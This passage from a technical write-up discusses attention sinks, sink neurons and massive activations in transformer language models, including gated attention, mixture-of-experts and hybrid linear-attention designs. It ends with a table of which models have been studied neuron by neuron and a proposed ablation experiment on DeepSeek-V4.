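The last two rows are inferences, and nobody seems to have looked for such neurons. The search should be easiest with gated attention, because a neuron's output weights could be compared directly with $w_g$, without the BOS key or any correction for distance.

Sink neurons would be less necessary in either design. Fu and colleagues projected queries and keys into two dimensions and found that the first token's key no longer stands apart in models with learned sinks or gates. They also trained models of all three designs with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. The two newer designs scored higher on average at every size, by less than one percentage point, so models of these sizes can do without the first token as a sink.

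Adding a gate to a finished model can still hurt its performance. Shi and colleagues added gated attention to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, and the model scored 49.5% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 53.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B the scores were 52.7% and 60.1%. This helps explain how a component can be dispensable in the sense of Ran-Milo and colleagues and still matter in a particular model. A trained model has come to rely on the component, even though training could have found a replacement if it had never been there.

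Li and colleagues suggest that gates suppress super neurons. In layer 1 of their gated models, the gates open wider at later positions, and the first token's output no longer varies more across texts than other tokens' outputs do. These measurements concern attention outputs, so the claim about neurons remains a guess. Massive activations and attention sinks can also occur separately, so a missing sink doesn't prove that the neurons that produce massive activations are gone.

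Fu and colleagues report that the learned sink parameter in DeepSeek-V4 doesn't absorb all the spare attention, and that the first token can still receive a substantial share. They give no figures and don't say which part of the model directs attention to the first token. It could be sink neurons or the attention weights alone. Fu and colleagues also warn that gated models might develop similar hidden sinks.

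### Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models

Many recent models replace each feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A sink neuron in such a mixture-of-experts model would belong to one expert and could act only if the router sent the first token there. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in these models, and links the sink to massive activations that bias the router. This narrows the search, but each expert still contains many neurons.

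The survey also describes how some of these models deal with sinks. MiMo-V2-Flash uses a learned bias, as GPT-OSS does. LongCat-Flash's pretraining adds penalties to suppress both sinks and massive activations. Comparing its first-token neurons with those of a similar model trained without the penalties would be informative, if such a model exists.

Hybrid models use full attention in only some layers. The others use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces the largest activation values for every token of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in models with different proportions of full-attention and linear-attention layers. The largest values concentrate at "Summer" and the first full stop, the same kinds of position as in Llama-2-7B.

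When full-attention layers are rare, the values form separate spikes just before each of them. As full attention becomes more common, the spikes merge into the long plateau seen in ordinary models. A hybrid model may therefore have several groups of sink neurons that each write the values shortly before a full-attention layer uses them, and other neurons that remove the values afterwards. The paper's layer-by-layer pattern fits this idea, but confirming it would require ablating individual neurons.

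### Which models researchers have examined neuron by neuron

| Models | Closest examination |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Sink neurons identified and removed, with norms measured |
| GPT-2 medium | Deactivation and activation neurons tested, BOS neurons found but not removed |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Layer of onset located |
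| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B | Activity of attention heads measured |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Attention to the first token reported without figures |

The models in the first two rows date from 2019 to 2024, and none is current. No published study seems to identify individual sink or deactivation neurons in GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash or LongCat-Flash, though a little-noticed one may exist. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models because the tests require access to the weights.

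DeepSeek-V4 would be a good place to start because it has a learned sink and still attends to the first token. One could rank the neurons in the experts that process the first token by how much each contributes at that position, remove the top-ranked neurons at that position only, and check whether attention moves to the learned sink.
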